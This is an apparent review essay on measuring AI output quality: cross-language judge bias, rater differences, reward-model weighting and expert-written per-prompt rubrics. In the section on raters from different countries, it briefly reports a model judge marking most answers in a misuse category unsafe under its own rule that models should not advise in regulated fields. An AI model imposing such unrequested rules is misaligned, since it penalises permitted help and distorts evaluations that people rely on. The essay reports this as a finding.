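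The rankings did change on another measure, how well the judge could work out the original settings from a dialogue. The published averages imply a tau of only 0.1 to 0.2. Some of that change may be noise, though, because the task was very hard. In a check on the Finnish dialogues, the judges identified the industry only about 10% of the time.

Stable rankings across languages don't make the scores comparable. The six models ranked in the same order for grammar in all three languages, but their average score was 2.22 in Estonian, 2.65 in Finnish and 2.67 in Hungarian. Either the models write worse Estonian or the judge is stricter with it, and the scores alone can't distinguish the two. The human ratings can't either, because they cover only 100 dialogues, all in Estonian. The three annotators also agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.385 for coherence and 0.321 for fluency.

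Many researchers collect no human ratings in the languages they study. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviews 33 papers that used model judges on languages other than English. In 23 of them, the researchers compared the judge with human ratings or known answers in at least one language. Some made this comparison only in English, including for a judge built to rate coherence in English, French, German, Italian and Chinese. Eight papers had no check, and three of those used judges on texts in languages with little training data, such as Nepali and Yoruba. The review covers only one archive of academic papers, so company practice may be better or worse.

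Skipping this check is risky because a judge can make errors in other languages that validation in English would miss. According to the same review, Watts and colleagues found that people and model judges agreed less on direct scores, especially in Bengali and Odia. Hada and colleagues found that GPT-4 tended to give higher scores when people disagreed, most of all in languages with little training data or a non-Latin script.

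### Questions that become harder in translation

The most detailed search for differential item functioning across languages concerns test questions, not rubric scores. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) gave about 100 small and medium-sized models 250 math problems in 11 languages and 400 general-knowledge questions in seven, with each answer scored as right or wrong.

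They estimated every question's difficulty and discrimination separately in each language. Difficulty carried over moderately well. On the math problems, the average rank correlation between two languages was 0.48 for difficulty and 0.10 for discrimination. The low figure for discrimination isn't just noise, because estimates from two halves of the models within one language had a correlation of 0.61. A question therefore often separated strong models from weak ones better or worse in Swahili than in English.

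Dhar and colleagues had to put the languages on a common scale to find the questions responsible for shifts in difficulty. Analyzing each language separately gives each its own zero point, so a difficulty of 1 in English may not equal a difficulty of 1 in Swahili. For *anchor items*, they chose the quarter of the questions whose difficulty rank changed least across languages, and assumed that the difficulty of these questions had stayed the same.

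For example, suppose the anchors average 0.8 logits higher on the Swahili scale than on the English one. A question at 1.0 in English should then be at 1.8 in Swahili. If it is at 3.0 instead, it is 1.2 logits harder than expected. After the correction for the language as a whole, a model with a 50% chance of answering it correctly in English would have only a 23% chance in Swahili. The researchers tested each such shift against its standard error and adjusted for the large number of tests.

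On average, 48.3% of the math problems and 31.8% of the general-knowledge questions shifted significantly from English. The share of general-knowledge questions that shifted was 21% for Spanish but 69% for Swahili. Some questions kept almost the same rank in every language, while others moved across nearly the whole range. A test developer could therefore retranslate or remove particular questions without dropping a language.

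Dhar and colleagues also conclude that science questions are more stable than others. The order of difficulty was more similar across languages in science and medicine than in other subjects, but science, technology and mathematics also had the highest share of shifted questions, 45.1%, compared with 23.5% in the humanities. Both results are possible if science questions are further apart in difficulty, because a question can then shift a long way without changing its rank. Shifts may also be easier to detect in subjects where the models' answers vary more. Whether science questions are more stable therefore depends on whether a developer needs their order of difficulty or their actual difficulty to stay the same across languages.

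The method depends heavily on its anchors. If translation into Swahili made every question harder by the same amount, the anchors would shift too, and the models would appear weaker than they are. A uniformly severe judge would cause the same problem.

No judge had to interpret a rubric in this study, so the percentages are not direct evidence about completeness or coherence. A developer could still use the procedure by treating a rubric's criteria as items. "Names the maximum dose" probably means the same thing in English and Hindi, so it might serve as an anchor. The analysis could then show how much a criterion such as "Uses a suitably polite tone", which might not keep its meaning, differs between the two languages.

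### Raters from different countries

When people in different countries rate the same responses differently, differences in the responses can't be the cause. DICES-990, a widely used collection described in *SimBench* (2025), contains 990 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot, and 173 raters from the United States and India judged the last reply of each. One question asked whether the reply was unsafe for any reason, including harmful content, bias and misinformation, and raters could answer yes, no or unsure. A related study, *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2023), found significant differences in safety judgments between raters from different regions and between those from different annotation platforms. Part of an apparent national difference may therefore come from how researchers recruited the raters.

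Suppose raters in one country call 40% of a set of replies unsafe, and raters in another call 30% of the same set unsafe. If the groups differ only in severity, the stricter group should flag everything the other flags and some more, apart from random error. If they have different ideas of safety, each group will flag replies that the other accepts.

Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) offer a way to investigate this when raters use a graded scale, in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*. In their model, a reply has a true severity, which each rater perceives in their own way and then turns into a score. Since nobody can observe the true severity, they compare the scores with a reference, either the verdicts of trained raters who follow guidelines or the judgments of other people in the crowd.

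In a hypothetical example, three groups of raters score harmfulness from 1 to 4. For each score they give, the table shows the share of replies that are unsafe according to the reference.

| Score given | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% | 30% |
| 2 | 30% | 10% | 35% |
| 3 | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| 4 | 90% | 60% | 35% |

Group B's scores rise with severity just as group A's do, but B gives a 3 where A gives a 2, and a 4 where A gives a 3. An analyst could therefore convert one group's scores into the other's. Group C's scores hardly relate to the reference, so converting them won't help.

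Mishra and colleagues turn this idea into two measures. *Ordering* is how steadily the share of unsafe replies rises with the score. The second measure, which could be called *separation*, is the probability that an unsafe reply gets a higher score than a safe one. A rater who uses only the two ends of the scale, but always correctly, gets the maximum for separation but less for ordering. A low result for ordering alone therefore suggests that the cause is how the rater uses the scale.

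Low results on both measures are harder to interpret. If the guidelines come from one country and leave out, say, insults to religion, raters elsewhere who take such insults seriously may look like group C. They would seem unresponsive on these measures when they actually have a different idea of safety. Mishra and colleagues accept that their results depend on the choice of reference. Comparing raters with others from the same country would help distinguish careless raters from those who consistently apply a different standard.

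Another approach is to ask people to choose between two options, which removes the effect of any general tendency to give high or low scores. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an international survey about AI policy, used both formats. On a 7-point scale, Chinese respondents rated every proposal higher than people in other countries did. The survey's researchers attributed this to response style, and they found that both formats ranked countries in much the same order by how strongly people preferred safety to innovation. But forced choices don't measure overall levels of support, so they would also hide a real difference if Chinese respondents supported all the proposals more. Anchoring vignettes, which are fixed examples that everyone rates, are one way to compare levels as well.

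Model judges can also apply different safety standards, even within one language. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) compared several judges' scores for English answers on six dimensions. In one category of misuse, Claude Haiku rated most answers unsafe, giving the reason that a language model should not offer such advice in regulated fields. The other judges did not apply that rule. If a developer used Haiku for one language and a different judge for another, the difference between the judges' rules could look like a difference between the languages.

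*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) applied one safety scale to real conversations in four countries, including India, Brazil and Pakistan. In every country, questions about a medical condition and its care had the highest share of high-risk answers (40–48%), while requests for general health information had a much lower share (8–12%). That pattern would hold even if the scoring were somewhat stricter in one country than in another. The share of conversations scored 7, the most common score, ranged from 31% to 46% across countries. Those shares can be compared only if a 7 requires equally safe advice in each country, which the consistent ranking of topics by risk doesn't establish.

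## What happens when people give one overall preference

Many developers avoid points and ask people which of two responses to the same prompt is better. The rater doesn't have to decide whether a memo deserves a 3 or a 4, and there are no separate scores for a halo effect to distort. But the choice still depends on how much the rater cares about each quality, which may change from task to task.

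### From choices to a reward

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how Nvidia collected more than 40,000 overall preferences. The prompts came from people's conversations with chatbots, and two different models answered each one. Three to five people read both answers, rated the pair from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), and explained their choice in a sentence or two. The researchers dropped a pair if anyone had marked both answers as invalid. For each remaining pair, they averaged the three closest ratings, or dropped the pair if those three were more than two points apart. Agreement in the published data is very high (a weighted kappa of 0.89), partly because the researchers discarded ratings that disagreed.

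Developers use these preferences to train a *reward model*, a language model adapted to give each response a single number, R. The usual formula, as written in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), is

P(A over B) = σ(R(A) − R(B))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) converts a difference in rewards into a probability. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one unit gives 73%. This is the Bradley–Terry model. Training adjusts the rewards until the responses people chose usually have higher rewards than the ones they rejected. The developer then trains a chatbot to write responses with high rewards.

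If a rater's overall impression is a weighted sum of several qualities, the formula becomes

P(A over B) = σ(Σ_k w_k(t)(x_Ak − x_Bk))

where x_Ak is how good response A seems on quality k, and w_k(t) is how much that quality counts on task t. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) also assumes that the weights depend on the prompt, and gives the example that factual accuracy far outweighs politeness in a knowledge question.

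### What a comparison cancels

If a rater takes c points off every memo's completeness score, the difference between two memos stays the same, because (x_A − c) − (x_B − c) = x_A − x_B. Comparing two responses therefore cancels out even this uniform severity, which an invariance test cannot detect.

Other differences between tasks do not cancel. In the factor model, x = τ + λq, where q is the true quality, so the difference between two responses is λ(q_A − q_B). The intercept τ disappears, but the loading λ remains, multiplied by the weight. If people choose between letters with little regard for coverage, we can't tell from their choices whether they don't care about it in letters or don't notice it. Subtraction also doesn't help if "completeness" means coverage in a memo and warmth in a letter.

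Cancellation also means that rewards may not be comparable across prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) point out in *Poolwise* that adding the same number to the rewards of all responses to one prompt leaves every comparison within that prompt unchanged. Preference training therefore doesn't determine that number, so a letter with a reward of 3.4 isn't necessarily better than a memo with a reward of 2.1. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) reports that one reward model scored identical responses 0.15 to 0.33 higher on average when only the race in the prompt changed from Black to white. A constant shift like this doesn't affect training that compares responses to the same prompt, but it would distort any comparison between prompts.

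Developers compare responses to different prompts when, for example, they pool responses to many prompts and keep the ones with the highest rewards as training data. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this kind of selection on HelpSteer, an older data set in which people rated helpfulness from 0 to 4. They trained matching pairs of small reward models. One model in each pair learned both the differences between responses to the same prompt and each prompt's average rating, while the other learned only the differences. At the larger model size, the model that learned only the differences was slightly better at ordering responses to the same prompt (76.1% of response pairs correct, against 75.3%). But when each model selected the top 30% of all responses, that model's selection had an average rating 0.118 points lower.

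Existing reward models had learned something useful about the differences between prompts anyway. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted each prompt's average reward, three models trained on preferences made selections that were 0.15 to 0.33 points worse. This doesn't prove that their rewards are comparable across tasks, because quality was itself scored on a fixed scale. If the HelpSteer raters gave letters scores that were too high, a reward model that did the same would seem to select well.

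### One set of weights for two tasks

Suppose response A scores 5 for correctness and 2 for style, and response B scores 3 and 5. A programmer choosing between two bug fixes might weight correctness at 0.8 and style at 0.2. Someone choosing between two letters might use 0.3 and 0.7. A reward model that learned one set of weights for both tasks from equal amounts of each might end up near the average, 0.55 and 0.45.

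| | Correctness | Style | Total, code weights | Total, letter weights | Total, pooled weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 5 | 2 | 4.4 | 2.9 | 3.65 |
| Response B | 3 | 5 | 3.4 | 4.4 | 3.9 |

According to the formula, people would choose A 73% of the time for code and B 82% of the time for letters. The pooled weights put B ahead on both tasks, so the model is wrong about code.

In this example, A wins whenever the weight on correctness is above 0.6. If more than 60% of the training data were code, the averaged weight on correctness would exceed 0.6, and the model would be right about code and wrong about letters. The mix of data therefore determines which task the model gets wrong. This error occurs only when each response is better in some way, because a response that is both more correct and better written wins under any positive weights.

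### The reasons people give

HelpSteer3-Preference provides some evidence about whether raters actually weigh qualities differently across tasks. Its guidelines gave all raters the same order of priorities: overall helpfulness, then correctness and completeness, then clarity. Length and complexity of language were mostly tiebreakers. But the guidelines defined overall helpfulness as accounting for all the other qualities, so raters still had to decide how much each one counted. Raters of code also had to consider whether it had enough comments and followed an established style, and raters working in other languages had to penalize answers in the wrong language.

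Wang and colleagues searched the raters' explanations for words related to each quality, such as "accurate" for correctness.

| | General | Science and mathematics | Code | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mention correctness | 49.4% | 62.4% | 55.1% | 41.9% |
| Mention coherence | 50.0% | 56.5% | 54.0% | 39.1% |
| Mention length or detail | 31.3% | 33.5% | 38.0% | 21.7% |
| Average length in characters | 228 | 223 | 247 | 144 |

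Wang and colleagues caution that the explanations for other languages are much shorter, so they mention less of everything. They also think that raters of code mentioned length more often because their instructions drew attention to comments. The fairest comparison is between science and general prompts, where the explanations were about equally long and neither group had extra instructions. They believe that raters mentioned correctness more often for science because facts matter more there than in other tasks, such as writing a story.

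That is plausible, but people also tend to mention a quality when the two responses differ in it. In the formula, each quality contributes its weight multiplied by the difference between the responses. If the models made more factual errors in science, raters would mention correctness more often there, even if they cared about it no more than in other tasks. The science raters also had to have a relevant degree, so they may have caught more errors.

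Reward models trained on different parts of the data differ more clearly. Wang and colleagues trained one on the English preferences and another on those in other languages, then tested both on pairs of correct and incorrect answers. When both answers were concise, each model ranked the correct one higher about 85% of the time. When the incorrect answer was longer, the figure fell to 59.8% for the English model but only to 78.3% for the multilingual one. Training on the English data evidently produced a stronger bias toward longer answers. However, a different company recruited the raters for each part, so the difference may come from the raters rather than the tasks.

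### Weights learned from preferences

In *EcomWriteBench*, Liang, Cui and colleagues (2026) estimated the weights directly for 69 writing tasks in online retail, such as product descriptions and replies to customers. They defined 37 abilities, including sticking to the evidence, showing empathy and keeping to a length limit. Three model judges scored each response from 0 to 10 on the abilities that applied to its task. People who work in retail chose between pairs of responses, and Liang and colleagues kept the 18,780 pairs on which all annotators agreed.

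They then looked for weights that would give the chosen response the higher total, fitting one set to all tasks, one to each of 13 categories, and one to each task. A penalty kept each category's weights close to the overall ones and each task's weights close to its category's, so that preferences from other tasks could help set the weights for a task with few of its own. The table shows how often the response people chose had the higher total on prompts left out of the fitting.

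| Weights | New prompts from known tasks | Tasks left out entirely |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 82.5% | 82.6% |
| One set for all tasks | 85.2% | 84.6% |
| One set per category | 87.1% | 84.8% |
| One set per task | 89.0% | – |

The weights differed by category. Content and fit to the customer's intent had 42% of the total weight in customer service, while format had 42% in food delivery recommendations, which appear in a fixed layout. When Liang and colleagues resampled the prompts and fitted the weights again, each of these categories kept the same top group of abilities at least 96% of the time. User reviews, a category with only one task, kept the same top group 51% of the time.

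Using separate weights for each task added 3.8 percentage points over a single set. That gain may be slightly too high, because Liang and colleagues chose the strength of the penalties using the same results they report. On a larger set of pairs that included some disagreement between annotators, the gain was 2.2 points. The single set still did fairly well, and for a new task, the weights for its category were not significantly better. A developer who has preferences for a task should therefore probably fit weights to it, but a developer who has none gains little by using weights from similar tasks.

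These weights also combine how much a quality matters with how well the judges measure it, like the product of weight and loading in the formula. Empathy might have a low weight on some task because shoppers don't need it there, or because the judges can't recognize it in that kind of text.

### Weights estimated from the prompt

When nobody has collected preferences for a task, a language model can estimate the weights from the prompt and the list of criteria. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, had GPT-4.1 compare the criteria two at a time and pick the more important one for that prompt. It compared each pair in both orders, and a criterion counted as more important only if it was picked both times. The method aims to give that criterion a fixed multiple of the other's weight, and a standard calculation finds the weights that best fit all the comparisons. If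 the comparisons contradict one another too much, the model repeats them.

One of their examples asks for the capital of France. Suppose the three criteria are that the answer is correct, has a heading and ends in a friendly way. With equal weights, a plain "Paris" scores 1/3, while a wrong answer with a heading and a friendly ending scores 2/3. If correctness ranks above each of the other two criteria and gets three times the weight of each, the weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and "Paris" wins by 0.6 to 0.4.

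On six sets of paired responses, this method agreed with the labels 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points more often than equal weights did. Asking GPT-4.1 to assign all the weights at once changed agreement by only −0.9 to +0.8 points. In most tests, chatbots trained with the new weighted scores as rewards also did better than those trained with equal weights. Yang, Pan and colleagues tuned two settings for each set of responses, which may overstate the method's accuracy, although accuracy was stable across a range of multiples. They also warn that the model may lack the knowledge to judge importance in a field like health care.

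The gains show that some criteria matter more than others on a given prompt. They are weaker evidence that a quality's importance changes between tasks, because each prompt had its own criteria. Part of the gain may also come from not double-counting overlapping criteria. On one set of research questions, an existing method that reduces the weight of overlapping criteria but ignores their importance reached 61.0%, compared with 61.2% for the new method and 58.3% for equal weights.

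### Whether a reward model can learn the weights by itself

The pooled model in the worked example had to use the same weights for every task. Real reward models take the prompt as input along with the response, so one could learn to give correctness a weight of 0.8 for code and 0.3 for letters. The Bradley–Terry formula allows this, and such a model would predict people's choices better than one with any single set of weights.

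*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested whether reward models adjust to the prompt in this way. For each of 1,097 requests, language models wrote four responses in different styles, then four versions of the prompt, each calling for one of those styles. For a request to define armed robbery, one version asked for a precise legal definition, which suited a terse, formal response. Another asked for an explanation for a teenagers' safety workshop, which suited a casual, wordy one.

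A reward model that ignored the prompt would rank the four responses in the same order every time. It would be right about exactly half of the pairs and put the right response first 25% of the time. The best of the 24 reward models was right about 70% of pairs and put the right response first 49% of the time, so it clearly took the prompt into account, but often incorrectly. Some of its apparent errors may be reasonable, since language models decided which response suited each prompt and people checked only a fifth of the items. But reward models may do worse on ordinary requests, because the test prompts were written to make the desired style clear, and someone who asks for a condolence letter rarely explains that warmth matters more than detail.

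The HelpSteer3 results are also mixed. Wang and colleagues trained two types of reward model on parts of the data and on all of it. Conventional models return only a score, whereas *generative* ones write a critique first. The table shows their accuracy on two benchmarks.

| Training data | Conventional, RM-Bench | Conventional, JudgeBench | Generative, RM-Bench | Generative, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
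| English only | 79.9% | 73.7% | 82.8% | 73.4% |
| Other languages only | 82.4% | 69.4% | 84.2% | 72.3% |
| All | 78.5% | 68.9% | 82.7% | 75.1% |

The conventional model trained on all the data did worse on both benchmarks than either model trained on part of it. Its input showed which language a prompt was in, but it apparently couldn't make good use of the conflicting preferences about length. The generative model did better on JudgeBench when trained on all the data, and almost as well on RM-Bench as the English version. Wang and colleagues conclude that generative models adapt better to different kinds of data. Writing a critique may help a model consider what matters for a particular prompt, but the two types also started from different language models, so the critique may not be the only reason. A generative model needs more than 100 times as much computation per score, which makes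 it hard to use in training.

Whether a reward model has learned the right weights also depends on whose judgment it should match. On JudgeBench's coding questions, a conventional model trained only on code preferences was right 54.8% of the time, while one trained only on science preferences was right 66.7%. This may be because JudgeBench scores code only on whether it works, while the people who rated code also considered comments and style. The gap is probably only about five pairs, since the scores suggest that the set has 42. On RM-Bench's code questions, the science model led by just 3 points. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) reports that reward models often do poorly at capturing preferences on several dimensions.

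### Whether the choices are preferences at all

All of this assumes that people have preferences for a reward model to learn. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that this is often untrue. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training a model on human preferences.) They draw on survey research since the 1960s, which found that many people's answers to the same political question change almost at random when they are asked again months later. These answers are called *non-attitudes* because there is no opinion behind them. Other people construct a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, and may construct a different one the next day.

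Ghafouri and colleagues looked for non-attitudes and constructed preferences in two collections of human ratings. In PRISM, they found 44 cases in which a person rated an identical exchange at least 15 points differently on different occasions. One person rated "Hello" followed by an offer of help at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 57% of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 32% as constructed preferences. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100, they compared ratings of three pairs of prompts with the same meaning but different wording. A person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to one wording of a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the other.

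If 30% of raters in the worked example chose at random, the share who chose A for code would fall from 73% to 66%, but A would still win. Random answers like these cancel out in large data sets, but Ghafouri and colleagues argue that raters' inconsistency isn't random. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average, and leaving out the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. But a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so some of the link between inconsistency and lower ratings may be a ceiling effect, like those in the debate about values across countries.

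Ghafouri and colleagues report that the inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks, which counts against the reply that raters weren't paying attention and that better quality control would be enough. They accept that more elaborate statistical models can allow for unreliable raters, but argue that a non-attitude should be left out, while a preference that depends on wording still contains some information.

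Ghafouri and colleagues' evidence is weaker for choices between two responses, because both of their experiments used scores for single items. A rater's mood can change those scores without changing which response they prefer. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. They also say it is unknown whether removing inconsistent ratings would produce better reward models.

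Ghafouri and colleagues give an example in which one person takes "helpful" to mean informative, another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, and a third takes it to mean actionable. Each could have genuine preferences and give the same answers every time, so checks for consistency would not reveal that they were judging different qualities. To find that out, a researcher would have to ask them what they meant or test for differential item functioning.

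## Writing a separate rubric for each task or prompt

A developer can avoid disagreements about what "helpful" means by asking the judge what the response contains instead. Someone writes a list of criteria for each prompt, and the judge decides whether the response meets each one. For the condolence letter, the list might require the letter to name the woman who died, recall something about her and offer help. HealthBench, ResearchRubrics and PRBench work roughly this way, with experts writing the criteria.

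### From an expert's criteria to a total

For *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) collected 1,100 questions about law and finance from 182 professionals. For each question, its writer listed 10 to 30 criteria and gave each a weight from −10 to 10. Weights of 8 or more are for requirements "without which the response would fail to adequately address the prompt", and weights of 1 to 3 are for optional extras. Negative weights penalize faults, such as discussing an irrelevant section of the tax code. Each criterion should cover only one thing, and most readers should agree on whether a response meets it.

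In one conversation, a user asks how to keep a bank's liquidity ratio above the legal minimum during a market shock. (The ratio divides the bank's most easily sold assets by the cash it would lose in 30 days of stress.) The user then asks which early warnings to watch for and what steps to take. The expert wrote 17 criteria for the final answer, including these:

| Criterion (shortened) | Weight |
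|---|---|
| States the formula for the liquidity ratio | 10 |
| Gives at least three numerical warning triggers | 10 |
| Assigns the duties for each step to a named role | 7 |
| Mentions at least two payment deadlines | 6 |
| Gives a backup in case secured credit lines shrink | 4 |
| Says that trades that worsen liquidity incur extra charges | 3 |

The judge, o4-mini, gives a verdict on each criterion, and the software divides the points earned by the sum of the positive weights, as in *Autorubric*. Here the 17 weights add up to 124. A response that misses the formula, the triggers and the backup but meets every other criterion scores (124 − 24)/124, or 81%. A model's overall score is its average score across all prompts.

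### What specific criteria settle

Specific criteria can supply knowledge that a judge lacks. In another PRBench question, a New Hampshire lawyer's client faces a wiretapping charge after filming a police officer. The first criterion gives 10 points for citing *Glik v. Cunniffe*, a court decision about recording the police. A judge that had never heard of the case could check whether the response cites it, but probably wouldn't notice its absence if asked only whether the response was complete. By contrast, the top level of a generic essay scale in *Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring* (2026) requires "a clear and consistent command of this trait", so the rater has to decide what counts as clear and consistent command.

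Model judges agree with experts fairly well on such criteria. Akyürek and colleagues had two experts and several models judge responses to 101 PRBench tasks. Chance-corrected agreement (kappa) with the experts was 0.603 for o4-mini, 0.605 for GPT-4.1 and 0.535 for Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 0.589 between the two experts. So o4-mini and GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. In *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of legal tasks, a Qwen judge gave the same verdict as legal experts on 79% of criteria, with a kappa of 0.589.

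*RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured the judges' agreement with experts using macro F1. For each possible verdict, F1 combines how often the judge is right when it gives that verdict with how often it gives that verdict when the experts do. Macro F1 is the average over the verdicts. It was 0.72–0.76 when the judges could answer only yes or no, slightly above the 0.709 that the paper cites for HealthBench. When the judges could also answer "partially satisfied", it fell to 0.53–0.57.

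Some of this fall is expected, because random guessing scores about 0.5 with two equally common verdicts and 0.33 with three. But if we rescale the best results so that guessing scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1, they still fall from 0.52 with two verdicts to 0.35 with three. Partial credit therefore seems to make judges and experts disagree more. It also did not change the ranking of the three research systems tested.

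A kappa of about 0.6 leaves plenty of disagreement, even on criteria meant to be objective. One of the finance criteria requires a response to explain the concept of a collateral upgrade, and two experts might reasonably differ on whether a single sentence is enough. These studies also didn't have the same judges score the same responses with a fixed rubric, so it is unclear how much of the agreement comes from the specific criteria.

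The criteria are also expensive. ResearchRubrics took more than 2,800 hours of human work for 101 prompts, or about 28 hours per prompt.

### What a score of 70% means

A score of 70% can mean different things on different prompts, because experts ask for more on some prompts than on others. It always means 70% of what an expert wanted, but only in the way that a 4 on a fixed rubric might always mean "most of what this task needs". The best scores in PRBench were 51% for finance and 50% for law, but this doesn't mean that models were equally good at both, because different people wrote the criteria, and those for law had very high and very low weights more often. Writing criteria for each prompt therefore moves some of the severity from the judge to the author, who can lower scores by listing difficult criteria, much as a strict judge lowers them by rejecting good answers.

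*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) shows how much scores can depend on the rubric writer's choices. It reanalyzes MoReBench, for which philosophers wrote criteria for scoring responses to moral dilemmas. Their instructions called for criteria that most good responses would meet, whichever line of argument they took. GPT-5.4 flagged 44% of the 11,450 criteria for 500 dilemmas as breaking this rule and proposed more general versions, which Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed. When the same responses were scored with the new criteria, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9% to 89.3%.

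Many of the human-written criteria contained extra conditions. Zhu and Lazar paired human-written criteria with model-written ones that made the same or a similar point, and tested both on the same response. Across the 5,181 pairs, responses met the human-written criterion 81.4% of the time and the model-written one 89.4% of the time. The difference was still 4 percentage points for the pairs with the most similar wording. People were more likely than models to add a word such as "honestly" or to combine two requirements, as in "suitable and humane".

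Zhu and Lazar conclude that models reason about morality much better than MoReBench had suggested. The higher scores alone are weak evidence for this, since easier criteria would raise any model's score. Neither 70.9% nor 89.3% is the correct score in an absolute sense. With the more general criteria, the gap between the highest and lowest scores also shrank from 11.7 to 7.6 points, and Gemma 3 4B, a small model, came within about a point of Claude Opus 4.6.

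Machine-written criteria aren't always an improvement. In ResearchRubrics, macro F1 for yes-or-no verdicts fell from 0.72–0.76 to 0.51–0.56 when a language model expanded the criteria.

A percentage can also be hard to interpret on a single prompt. In the liquidity example, a response could miss all four of the 10-point criteria and still score 84/124, or 68%. Sharma and colleagues similarly note that a score of 60% might reflect dangerous gaps in the core requirements or just a lack of polish. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) estimates quality from the whole pattern of verdicts instead of adding up points. But it defines quality separately for each rubric, so the method doesn't put different prompts on a common scale.

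Even the choice between a reward and a penalty affects the total. Suppose a rubric has 20 positive points and a 10-point penalty for a certain error. A response that earns 10 points and avoids the error scores 10/20, or 50%. If the expert had instead given 10 points for avoiding the error, the same response would score 20/30, or 67%. Akyürek and colleagues therefore also calculate a normalized score:

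normalized score = (points earned − lowest possible points) / (highest possible points − lowest possible points)

This gives (10 + 10)/(20 + 10), or 67%, with either wording. It also puts every prompt's scores on a scale from 0 to 1, which removes one obstacle to comparing them. But a 67% on a prompt with easy criteria still isn't equivalent to a 67% on one with hard criteria.

None of this prevents a developer from comparing two models that answered the same prompts, because both face the same criteria.

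### Whether experts choose the right weights

Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, checked the weights in 60 expert-written rubrics, half for professional work and half for command-line tasks. A panel of five voted on whether each criterion was essential. Aich and colleagues converted the votes to a *content validity ratio*, which is 1 if all five voters call a criterion essential, 0.6 if four do and −1 if none do. They calculated the rank correlation between these ratios and the weights.

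The average correlation was only 0.195. It was negative in 10 of the 48 rubrics where it could be calculated, meaning the criteria with more weight tended to be less essential. In the other 12 rubrics, every criterion had the same ratio, so there was no ranking to compare.

But GPT-5.5 played all five experts on the panel, including, for example, a cardiologist and a compliance officer for a task about emergency heart care. The results therefore show that human experts and GPT-5.5 disagree about what is essential, and the human experts may be right. Some of the ten negative correlations may also be due to chance. The published figures imply that the correlations had a standard deviation of about 0.3, which is roughly what random variation would produce in rubrics with a dozen criteria each.

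Another of their results depends less on the ranking. On average, a response that failed only the essential criterion with the least weight would keep 95% of its score. Long rubrics make this almost unavoidable, since each of 20 equally weighted criteria is worth only 5%. A developer could estimate better weights from people's preferences, as *EcomWriteBench* did, but might also need a rule that a response fails if it misses any essential criterion.

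### Fixed and specific rubrics compared

There is little evidence from direct comparisons. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organization RAND, compared five ways for a model judge to apply a rubric, using four sets of responses that people, mostly specialists, had already graded. The simplest method gave the judge the whole rubric in one request. Another had a model first rewrite the rubric in more detail, and a third used software to tune the prompt automatically. The last two split the rubric up. If a question came with a list of required items, the judge checked each item separately. If the rubric was a general scale, a model first broke it into weighted subcriteria.

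The table compares the whole rubric with whichever form of splitting Dev and colleagues used. It gives the average error as a percentage of the scale, so lower is better.

| Responses | GPT-4.1, whole rubric | GPT-4.1, split | Claude 3.5 Haiku, whole rubric | Claude 3.5 Haiku, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | 13.4 | 13.6 | 13.6 | 18.0 |
| Replies to harmful requests | 9.8 | 23.5 | 13.3 | 38.7 |
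| Biology answers | 12.0 | 14.4 | 26.3 | 15.5 |
| Attempts to order DNA | 3.8 | 8.6 | 6.0 | 8.1 |

The whole rubric did better in seven of the eight comparisons, although some of the differences are within the margin of error. On the biology answers, splitting the rubric helped all three smaller judges and slightly hurt the two larger ones. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models have difficulty applying many criteria at once. Rewriting the rubric and tuning the prompt often made the results worse. With GPT-4.1, both raised the error on replies to harmful requests to more than 40%.

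The report's headline result, that the single rubric reduced error by 9 to 25 percentage points, comes from a comparison with weaker judge models that also used the single rubric. It therefore shows the benefit of a better judge rather than a simpler method.

These results are only indirect evidence about fixed and specific rubrics. On the biology answers, both methods used criteria that experts had written for each question. On the essays, the human graders had given one overall grade on a general scale, which favors a judge that does the same. The comparison still suggests that a large model can apply a list of specific criteria in one request without making the total score less accurate. If a developer needs separate scores for each dimension, however, scoring them all in one request can increase the halo effect.

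In *CalibratedRubric*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared counting every criterion equally on every prompt with using a different scoring rule for each type of prompt. A model sorted the prompts into four types: weighing evidence, supporting a decision, handling a high-risk situation and creative work. For decisions, criteria about whether the advice was practical counted five times as much as others. For creative work, criteria about creativity counted three times as much. In high-risk situations, the response lost points for violations.

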